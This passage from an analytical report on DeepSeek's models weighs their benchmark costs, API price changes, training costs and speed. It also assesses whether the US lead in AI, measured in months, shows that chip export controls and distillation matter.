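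CAISI then averaged the cost over only those tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap because it gives up early. But it leaves out the money spent on failures, which a customer has to pay too. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the customer keeps trying until one succeeds, the expected cost is

cost per success = c / p

The correction would be small for these two models because their success rates were within a few points of each other on most of the tests. It would matter much more in a comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The tasks both models solved are also likely to be the easier ones, so the averages may be a poor guide to long, difficult jobs.

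The choice of benchmarks may also have understated DeepSeek's advantage. CAISI's method could not handle partial credit, so it left out PortBench, and it left out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the mini's run. Of the remaining seven benchmarks, five consist of questions with short answers and only two test agents, for which the cached price matters most.

The largest problem was that CAISI used DeepSeek's list price, and DeepSeek was soon selling V4 Pro for a quarter of that. The price tracker *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (LLM API 公開価格, 2026) shows the lower price by 7 May, six days after CAISI published. DeepSeek made the discount permanent on 22 May, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026), though some trackers still listed the old price in August. With all three prices cut to a quarter, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven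 benchmarks. It could then have written five times as much as GPT-5.4 mini before its output cost as much.

The discount did not last. By September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed separate prices for busy and quiet hours, and even at the lower rate V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as it had in the summer.

| V4 Pro's price per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
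| CAISI's evaluation, May 2026 | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| After the 75% cut | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 |
| September 2026, quiet hours | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 |
| September 2026, busy hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 |

OpenAI's prices had moved the other way. Its small GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output in September. On a task where output accounts for most of the cost, V4 Pro at its off-peak price would have had to generate about 40% less output than Luna to cost the same.

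So CAISI's cost result for V4 Pro applies to one week's prices. CAISI has not updated it, and its July report on GLM-5.2 has no cost comparison.

### Three cents a test

The best-known cost figures come from Artificial Analysis, which calculates the cost per task from the tokens a model uses on each benchmark, including cached text and reasoning, and weights the benchmarks as in its Intelligence Index. In August 2026 it put V4 Flash 0731 at 3 cents, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models*. Claude Fable 5 came to $3.15, 105 times as much. DeepSeek's model made headlines in many countries that week, usually with the hundredfold gap near the top.

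The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* lists the models' scores alongside their costs, and puts the leading American models about nine points above V4 Flash.

| Model | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | About $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 59 | $1.86 |
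| Claude Fable 5 | About 59 | $3.15 |

The full set of benchmarks cost $72.02, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*, and the average for one task was 3 cents. The Next Web also wrote, incorrectly, that 3 cents would pay for the full set.

The table's figure for Luna comes from a separate statement by Artificial Analysis that V4 Flash cost about 60% less per task than Luna. Luna is the fairest comparison because the two models are about equally capable, and against it V4 Flash's cost advantage shrinks from a hundredfold to two and a half times. The rest of the hundredfold gap is the premium customers pay for a stronger model. Still, 60% is a large saving, and Willison (2026) thought in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that the model might be the best value available for its ability.

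OpenAI narrowed the price gap by cutting Luna's price by 80% as V4 Flash came out, three weeks after Luna's own launch. If the cut applied equally to every kind of token, Luna had cost nearly 40 cents per task before it, about twelve times as much as V4 Flash. OpenAI made a similar cut in 2025, lowering the price of its flagship reasoning model by 80% within months of R1's release. DeepSeek may have pushed American prices down, but it was hardly the only cause, since Google and Meta were also selling cheap models by July 2026.

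DeepSeek then gave up much of its price advantage by raising V4 Flash's prices along with V4 Pro's. The price of output rose from $0.28 per million tokens in July to $0.66 or $1.32 by September, depending on the hour. Fresh and cached input prices also rose, by different amounts. With the same token use, the 3-cent cost would rise to 5 to 7 cents during quiet hours and 9 to 15 cents during busy ones. Luna would still cost 7 or 8 cents, so V4 Flash would be somewhat cheaper or about the same during quiet hours, which make up most of the week, and more expensive during busy hours.

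V4.1 Flash followed on 10 September and is a better model at a slightly lower price. It costs $0.26 per task at busy-hour rates in its October version. This can't be compared with the 3 cents, because Artificial Analysis had moved to longer and harder tasks. DeepSeek no longer has the lowest token prices. Franzen's September list has cheaper models from Meta and the Chinese company Xiaomi.

### Speed, busy hours and other hosts

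A low price may also reflect slow service. Processing many customers' requests together on the same chips lowers the cost of each request but makes customers wait longer. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek did this with R1 in 2025, which would partly explain the model's low price. DeepSeek's service took many seconds to produce the first word, then generated about 25 tokens a second, compared with 45 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Microsoft charged two and a half times as much for R1, and its service started answering 25 seconds sooner.

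DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1 Flash 1017, produces 230 tokens a second, about three times the median for comparable models. The large V4 Pro 0813 is still slow, taking almost 20 minutes per task against a median of 14. DeepSeek made V4.1 Flash faster by changing its design. *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash Cuts Memory and API Costs* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the model has 552 billion parameters but uses only about 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Using fewer parameters reduces the computing needed per token, so at least part of the low price reflects a real saving.

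The alternative explanation is that DeepSeek sells at a loss to win customers, which it could afford to do after raising more than $7 billion from outside investors in 2026, but its reported gross margin suggests otherwise. 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105*, a Chinese financial news report, cites people familiar with the business who put the margin on its paid model service above 50%. If they are right, customers were paying more than twice what the models cost to run, though not necessarily enough to cover the cost of developing them.

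DeepSeek charges half price outside its busy hours, which are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday. Those hours make up about a fifth of the week and fall in the evening and at night in the United States, so an American company that uses the models during office hours pays half price. Artificial Analysis used the full price for V4.1 Flash 1017 and V4 Pro 0813, so its cost figures for those two models are about double what such a company would pay.

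Many Western customers will not send their data to DeepSeek, so the price that matters to them is what other hosts charge. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 31 companies offering V4.1 Flash by October. One of them, Morph, charged about 2 cents per million tokens of input and 42 cents for output, well below DeepSeek's prices, but ran at 52 tokens a second. In November the price listed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, fell by 83% in a day, to 5 cents for input and 20 cents for output, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026). That site attributes the cut to DeepSeek, but a drop so large and sudden may only mean that a cheaper host had joined the list. Hosts can compete this way only because the model's weights are open, and nobody can undercut Anthropic on Claude in the same way. Some hosts run open models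 badly, so the cheapest may not match the scores that testers measured.

### What V3 cost to train

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives the training cost as $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this by multiplying the time its chips spent on the job by an assumed rent:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the work would have taken about eight weeks. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text accounted for almost all of the cost, at $5.33 million. Training the model to handle long documents cost another $240,000, and the final training to follow instructions cost only $10,000.

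The report states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and smaller experiments with designs and data. The figure also omits salaries, the cost of collecting text, and the cost of buying chips instead of renting them. V3 also learned from an early R1, whose training cost is not included. The later R1 paper put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000, calculated in the same narrow way.

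The figure is still a reasonable estimate of what repeating the run would cost someone who already knew exactly what to do.

In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's wider spending. It thought DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. The total is hundreds of times the figure for V3, but it isn't the cost of V3, because the same machines also serve customers, run experiments and train other models for years. The number of chips comes from SemiAnalysis's own sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

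### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that January that V3 was about as cheap as one should have expected. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computing, and he put the resulting fall in cost at about four times a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months before V3. Over that time the trend alone would make an equally good model three to four times cheaper. Amodei considered V3 weaker than Sonnet, by an amount he valued at a further factor of two. The expected saving is then

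about 4 × 2 = 8 times

and $5.6 million multiplied by eight is about $45 million. V3 would therefore beat the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than that, and "a few" tens of millions suggests that it probably cost less or about the same.

The argument is good, but its numbers are uncertain. Amodei runs a competitor and did not give the exact cost of Sonnet, or say whether his figure covers the same items as DeepSeek's. The factor of two for V3's inferiority is his own judgement. V3 was ahead of Sonnet in mathematics and behind it in software repair, so someone who cared mostly about mathematics would not consider V3 inferior. Without that factor, the expected saving is only fourfold, and V3 would beat the trend if Sonnet had cost more than about $22 million. The evidence fits a company that was on the trend or moderately ahead of it, but does not fit the popular story that DeepSeek had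 done for $6 million what cost US companies billions.

Keeping to the trend was still an achievement. Amodei himself wrote that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected saving. DeepSeek also published its methods, so its rivals could copy them.

DeepSeek has not published a comparable bill for V4. The model's size allows a rough guess. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, where V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. The computing needed for pre-training is roughly proportional to the active parameters times the number of tokens:

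V4 Pro's computing / V3's computing ≈ (49 / 37) × (V4 Pro's tokens / V3's tokens)

If V4 Pro had been trained on the same amount of text as V3, it would have taken about 1.3 times as much computing, or about $7 million at V3's rate. With twice as much text, it would have cost about $15 million. These figures leave out the later training in reasoning and agent work, which may have become a large part of the cost, and any difference in how efficiently DeepSeek used its chips. Each figure is therefore more a minimum than an estimate, and there is not yet a sound basis for saying whether V4 was cheap or expensive compared with GPT-5 or its successors.

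### At a fixed budget

In August 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash was the best of the well-known models for a budget of 3 to 7 cents per task. With a slightly larger budget, Luna was about as good. From 86 cents, Kimi K3 was better than either, and from about two dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was better still. DeepSeek had no model to offer customers willing to spend that much.

One way to spend more on a cheap model is to run it many times. For the price of one attempt by Sol, a customer could have had about 62 attempts by V4 Flash. If V4 Flash had a 5% chance of solving some problem, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

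1 − 0.95^62 ≈ 96%

Making 62 attempts at a task works best where a computer can check the answers, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. It is much less useful for a legal memo, because someone has to read all 62 versions. The attempts are also not really independent, since a model that lacks the skill for a task will usually fail it every time.

The latest results are worse for DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index in late October. On that version, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, while V4 Pro 0813 scored 23 at $1.77. GPT-6.1 Terra was among the ten best models at $0.96. Even at its off-peak price of about $0.89, V4 Pro costs nearly as much as Terra and is far less capable. DeepSeek seems to agree that V4 Pro is poor value, since it now sends V4 Pro customers to V4.1 Flash.

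V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 32 on the new index. Artificial Analysis did not give its cost when it announced the results, but applying V4.1 Flash's prices to the tokens V4 Pro 0813 used gives a rough range of 24 to 54 cents at busy hours and half that at quiet ones. The cost would be higher if V4.1 Flash uses more tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort scored 35 but cost 98 cents, so DeepSeek is probably still cheaper than Anthropic at that level of ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also scores about 35 at low effort, and if its cost falls tenfold from the highest setting to the lowest, as Opus's does, it would cost around 13 cents. That would match V4.1 Flash's cost at quiet hours or undercut it, with a slightly better score.

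## Do the figures show whether chip export controls work?

The figures alone don't show whether chip export controls work. Measuring the controls' effect would require comparing DeepSeek's actual lag with the lag it would have had if it could have bought any chip it wanted, and nobody has measured that. People on both sides of the argument have cited the figures as proof anyway, sometimes drawing opposite conclusions from the same number.

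### Supporters of the controls

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case for the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week after R1 came out. He described V3 as "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". That is somewhat longer than the six to seven and a half months that outsiders measured, apparently because he compared training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it, so the models were trained seven to ten months apart but released only six months apart.

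Amodei argued that V3 did not prove the controls had failed, but he did not claim that this lag proved they worked. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and he guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. A talented team with that many chips could be expected to train a strong model. But if DeepSeek's chip supply was not far below its rivals', as he wrote, the controls can't explain much of V3's lag either. Amodei expected them to matter later, when a frontier model would need millions of chips.

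Chris McGuire argued in an April 2026 Council on Foreign Relations commentary on DeepSeek's V4 that the controls were working. He cited estimates of a seven-month American lead, along with DeepSeek's own figure of three to six months. Seven months was a fair figure, since it was Epoch AI's average for the best Chinese model. McGuire credited the controls with helping to produce that lead and predicted that closing their loopholes would extend it to years. He did not estimate what the lead would have been without the controls.

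CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro, published a week later, fit the same argument. NIST drew no conclusion about chips from the result.

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) listed "lagging model capabilities" among the results of China's weakness in chipmaking equipment. In November it published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee, which warned that people could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The main example was an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. What the model can do is alarming, but five months is so close to six that the example is little evidence of whether the lag has shrunk.

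### Opponents and sceptics

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most prominent opponent of the controls, which cost his company sales. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that "the export control was a failure", according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). His reasons concerned chips rather than models. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, and he thought the controls had spurred on Chinese chipmakers and brought them government support.

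That November, Huang said in a statement that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI" (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*). He had by then failed to persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in China. His statement was wrong even as a rough description, because DeepSeek's newest model at the time, V3.2-Exp, had been about six months behind on the ECI when it came out. By July 2026, Huang was urging Washington not to ban Chinese open models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune).

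David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave an estimate much closer to the measurements. He said that since DeepSeek's launch the United States was "only maybe three to six months" ahead, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. R1 trailed by roughly that much in METR's measurements and on the ECI. DeepSeek gave the same range for V4 Pro, and McGuire quoted it as a sign that the American lead was holding, whereas Sacks used it to show how little lead was left.

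Chinese state media have preferred to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap had fallen to 3%, and added the 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. It reported both figures correctly, but neither measures the lag in months. The article also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was now two to three months behind. That comparison overstates how much DeepSeek has caught up, because V2, its model from before the breakthrough, was 14 months behind, and the ECI supports a lag of six to ten months for V4 Pro. The Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie told the newspaper that China still had to catch up in high-end chips, which is roughly the result that supporters of the controls want.

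Western outlets have made mistakes with the percentages too. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributed the 2.7% to DeepSeek's top model, but the Chinese chatbot in Stanford's comparison was ByteDance's.

A longer comparison looks worse for the controls. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, when the first controls took effect. By early 2025 estimates were in months, and in July 2026 the lead had "seemingly" shrunk to weeks. But the three-year figure was an expert guess, and the estimate of weeks was a first impression of new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On the ECI, the best Chinese model has never been more than 14 months behind since 2023, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four to five months behind in July.

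People drew opposite conclusions from R1. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by leading engineers to make better use of scarce computing power. A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued for smarter controls. People can therefore cite a strong Chinese model as a reason to drop the controls or to tighten them, depending on what they already believed.

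### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls on the lag would be

effect = actual lag − lag without the controls

The measured lag doesn't show how much the controls have slowed DeepSeek, because that depends on how far behind it would have been with free access to American chips. V4 Pro was about eight and a half months behind. If it would have been eight months behind without the controls, they have gained the United States two weeks, and if it would have been level, they have gained the whole eight and a half months. The effect could even be negative if Brookings is right that DeepSeek learned to do better because of the chip shortage.

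A company can trail for many reasons besides chips, such as having less money or experience, or finding it cheaper to follow than to lead. American makers of open-weight models could buy all the chips they could afford, yet the best Chinese open models overtook theirs in late 2024, according to *The ATOM Report*. This shows that free access to chips is not enough to keep a company at the front. It doesn't show that chips are unimportant, since those American companies had other priorities.

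Comparing Chinese companies with one another doesn't settle the question either. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which makes it hard for American firms to supply it, while ByteDance was reportedly setting up about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. If access to chips were the main limit on Chinese models, one would expect ByteDance to be well ahead of Z.ai. ByteDance had the top-rated Chinese chatbot in Arena's votes in March 2026, but the next month Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was nearly first among Chinese models on the ECI. Z.ai may have rented chips or bought them through others, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

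### Chips that got through, and chips bought earlier

The lag also can't show what strict controls would do, because Chinese companies have never faced strict controls.

In early 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of Nvidia chips. According to Amodei, the rules had allowed Nvidia to sell H800s to China until October 2023, and still allowed it to sell the weaker H20. Any H100s must have been smuggled. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it had probably bought legally more than a year before the model came out, so V3 is better evidence about the 2022 rules than about the 2024 rules.

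V3 also needed only 2,048 chips. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 Hoppers at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, which would put V3's chips at about $41 million. The Select Committee describes a single alleged smuggling operation that used a front company in California to export restricted chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Export controls are unlikely to stop a company from assembling a cluster the size of V3's. Amodei similarly argued that the controls were not designed to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a million would be far harder to hide.

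The evidence on V4 is less clear. McGuire reports that US officials say DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Blackwells, and notes that DeepSeek's V4 paper, unlike its V3 paper, does not name the chips. If the officials are right, V4 Pro lags despite being trained on some of the best chips in the world, though DeepSeek presumably had fewer of them than it wanted.

The controls also had large legal gaps. When the Select Committee reported in April 2026, Chinese companies could not import Blackwell chips but could rent them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made nearly three million components for Huawei's AI processors because another Chinese firm had ordered them as its own. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

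Supporters of export controls can fairly attribute a short lag to leaks in the controls, but this makes their position hard to test. If they also treat a long lag as evidence that the controls work, no measurement could count against their position. It would be testable if they predicted how much the lag should grow after a particular loophole closed.

Any effect of the controls would also take time to show up in the figures, because a company keeps using its chips for years after a ban and a new model can take many months to train and prepare. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after the H800 ban. Amodei expected the American advantage in chips to "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters, and models trained on those clusters have only recently begun to appear.

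The export rules have meanwhile been both tightened and loosened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider license applications for sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved Hopper chip, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and reports suggested that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. These approvals came too late to have much effect on V4 Pro, released in April. If Chinese models catch up in 2027, opponents of the controls could argue that they failed, while supporters could blame Washington's decision to loosen them.

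### Distillation

A company can also make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. Developers commonly distill their own models, or other developers' models with permission. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' terms, through fake accounts and intermediaries.

The US government took up the accusations in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had complained early in the year about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On 23 April, the day before V4 came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly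 issued an advisory naming six companies, including DeepSeek.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They added that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost for V3 leaves out the data it obtained through distillation. On Beijing's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that DeepSeek allegedly used four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and Grok 4 to make training data, partly for agent work.

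The published numbers are much smaller for DeepSeek than for its rivals. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank's report from October 2026, collects Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
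| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

DeepSeek's share is about a third of 1%, which some commentary has missed. Michael Horowitz, in the same Council on Foreign Relations piece as McGuire, wrote that DeepSeek alone had held more than sixteen million exchanges with Claude. That is about the combined total for MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

The counts are minimums, cover only Claude, and come from a competitor, and nobody has verified them independently. Still, they give some idea of scale. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens, about a hundredth of 1% of the text it used to pre-train V3. The exchanges could still be valuable, because the last stages of training need far less data than pre-training, and a small number of good examples can matter a great deal there. But 150,000 exchanges are unlikely to account for most of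 what V4 can do.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own scientific efforts. Some American analysts think distillation explains only part of that progress. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had made a roughly tenfold cut in the calculations for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the rest. He said they had to "because they had less compute to work with". McGuire, who accepts the accusations, also credits V4's developers with real engineering achievements of this kind.

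Efficiency is also an incomplete explanation. More efficient attention mainly reduces the computing power needed to process long texts. That frees computing power for other uses, but it doesn't directly explain how a model became good at mathematics or programming. DeepSeek may well have relied on both distillation and efficiency.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the steady lag as evidence of distillation. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and the institute argues that a repeated cycle of copying and releasing explains this better than independent work would. It suggests that without distillation the American lead might be "far larger than seven months". A steady lag is weak evidence for this, though the institute may be right. Two countries whose computing power and methods improved at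 the same rate would also stay a fixed distance apart, and so would a follower that read its rivals' papers and copied their ideas. SCSP is more careful, warning that a narrowing gap does not establish its cause and that benchmark results can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

If distillation has shortened the lag a lot, the lag is a poor measure of whether the chip controls work, because they restrict hardware, not access to chatbots. The controls could be working as intended even if the lag stays short. In that case, tightening them might achieve less than blocking the fake accounts.

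### From a chip shortage to months

A simple model can give a sense of how much a shortage of chips ought to matter. Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer uses multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower always has k times less. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of k. If that takes τ years, then

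g^τ = k, so τ = log(k) / log(g)

With k = 4 and g = 12, τ is 0.56 years, or about seven months. This matches the measured American lead, but the inputs are only illustrative, and other reasonable values give very different results.

Amodei's guess about DeepSeek's chips gives a k of 2 to 3. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts 74% of the world's computing power in the United States, which leaves at most 26% for China and makes the national ratio at least 2.8. That ratio is weak evidence about DeepSeek, however, because several companies share each country's total.

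The value of g is the growth in computing multiplied by the improvement in methods. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which is a rough stand-in for the growth of training runs. Estimates of the improvement in methods vary widely. An often-cited study of models up to 2023 found that the computing needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025 by tracking how quickly later models reached an ability with less computing, which is close to what matters for a follower. But a reader of the post's LessWrong version objected that a few models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their makers had used huge amounts of computing to compensate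 for poor methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency.

The table shows the lag in months for each of these rates. The k = 10 column shows a hypothetical case of much tighter controls.

| Yearly gain from better methods | g, with computing growing 2.6 times | Lag if k = 2 | Lag if k = 3 | Lag if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| 6 times | 15.6 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
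| 16 times | 41.6 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 60 times | 156 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

With Amodei's range for k, the model gives a lag of 1.5 to 6.5 months. V3's measured lag was 6 to 7.5 months, so a chip shortage could explain anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of it.

For the shortage alone to produce V4 Pro's lag of 8.6 months, k would have to be about 4 with the slowest rate in the table and 37 with the fastest. Nobody outside the companies knows the true value of k well enough to say which is right, so working backwards from the lag is no more helpful.

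The controls also account for only part of k. DeepSeek began as an offshoot of a hedge fund and would probably have owned fewer chips than Google even without them. If k is 4, and DeepSeek would otherwise have had half as many chips as its rivals, then the controls account for the remaining factor of 2. Because the formula uses logarithms, that factor accounts for half of the seven months.

McGuire's prediction of a lead measured in years looks hard to meet by this standard. With g = 12, a two-year lead requires k = 12² = 144, so the controls would have to leave Chinese developers with less than 1% of their American rivals' effective compute.

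### What the model assumes

The formula treats computing and methods as separate, but researchers need chips to find better methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model progress on methods as depending on spending on computing. If this dependence is strong, a shortage of chips sets the follower back more than the formula suggests, because it also slows the follower's research. McGuire's "years" would then be more plausible.

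The model also assumes that the follower can use every improvement the leader makes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* suggests that some improvements help only in large training runs. The transformer, the basic design of today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some smaller innovations saved none. A company with few chips would gain less from the improvements that depend on scale, so its lag would be longer.

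Distillation has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data as well as better algorithms. A follower that trains on a rival's answers is therefore, in effect, improving its methods faster than the leader did.

Finally, the model assumes that g is constant and the same for both sides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. If Chinese companies speed up as much, a given shortage of chips will set them back half as many months. If they don't, their lag will grow by about half a month every month, even if the chip rules don't change.

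### If methods matter more than computing

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

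The formula depends only on the total growth rate, g, so it doesn't directly show that chips, and therefore chip controls, are unimportant. A g of 12 gives the same lag whether methods improve threefold and computing grows fourfold, or methods improve sixfold and computing doubles.

The split does matter if new methods take time to reach China. Suppose they arrive d years late and improve by a factor of a each year. The lag becomes

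τ = (log(k) + d × log(a)) / log(g)

With k = 4 and g = 12, a six-month delay raises the lag from under seven months to about nine if a is 3, and to 11 if a is 6. So the more progress depends on methods, the more it matters how well American companies keep them secret. Chip controls don't affect research papers, departing employees or distillation, which shorten the delay.

Kaplan's figures also set an upper limit on how much smaller DeepSeek's training runs are. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on one to two times as much text as V3, its pre-training took 4.4 to 8.7 × 10²⁴. A Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would then have used 11 to 23 times as much as V4 Pro, and most Claude models used less than that. The true ratio could be far lower, especially since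 the V4 Pro figures leave out its later training.

Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better methods by running large numbers of experiments, and a company with more chips can run more of them. The argument that the controls will make China fall behind therefore depends less on keeping it from doing the largest training runs and more on limiting how many ideas it can try. The effect of trying fewer ideas would appear only slowly in benchmarks, and outsiders would find it very hard to separate from differences in talent.

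### Months, market share or computing capacity?

The controls are directly meant to limit China's advanced computing power, so computing capacity is the best measure of whether they do that. Amodei's main argument was about capacity, not the lag. He wanted to keep China from obtaining the millions of chips he thought a transformative AI system would need.

On this measure, the evidence that the controls have had an effect is fairly good. According to the Select Committee, US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. McGuire notes that when DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it acknowledged that it lacked the chips to serve the model to most customers. With chips, it is also easier than with models to estimate what would have happened without the controls. When the US government began to license H200s, Chinese companies reportedly moved to buy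 hundreds of thousands, so they evidently wanted far more chips than the rules had allowed. The 400,000 that might reach the leading companies would be about twice the most Huawei was expected to make in 2025.

Huang's figure, Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market, is a better measure of what the controls cost than of whether they work. Banning a company from selling its best products will almost inevitably lower its share. Nvidia's share could fall by half and the controls could still leave China with far fewer good chips than it would otherwise have had. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. If the controls help Huawei become a serious competitor, China may eventually have more computing power than if it had kept relying on Nvidia. But that depends on chipmaking equipment, in which China is still weak.

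Chip controls can do little to limit how widely DeepSeek's models are used, because anyone can download the weights and run them on chips outside China. According to China Daily, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter in the month to early October 2026, handling about 85 trillion tokens. Horowitz argues that the most important contest is over which country's AI the world adopts, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's goal as using AI throughout its economy rather than reaching human-level AI first.

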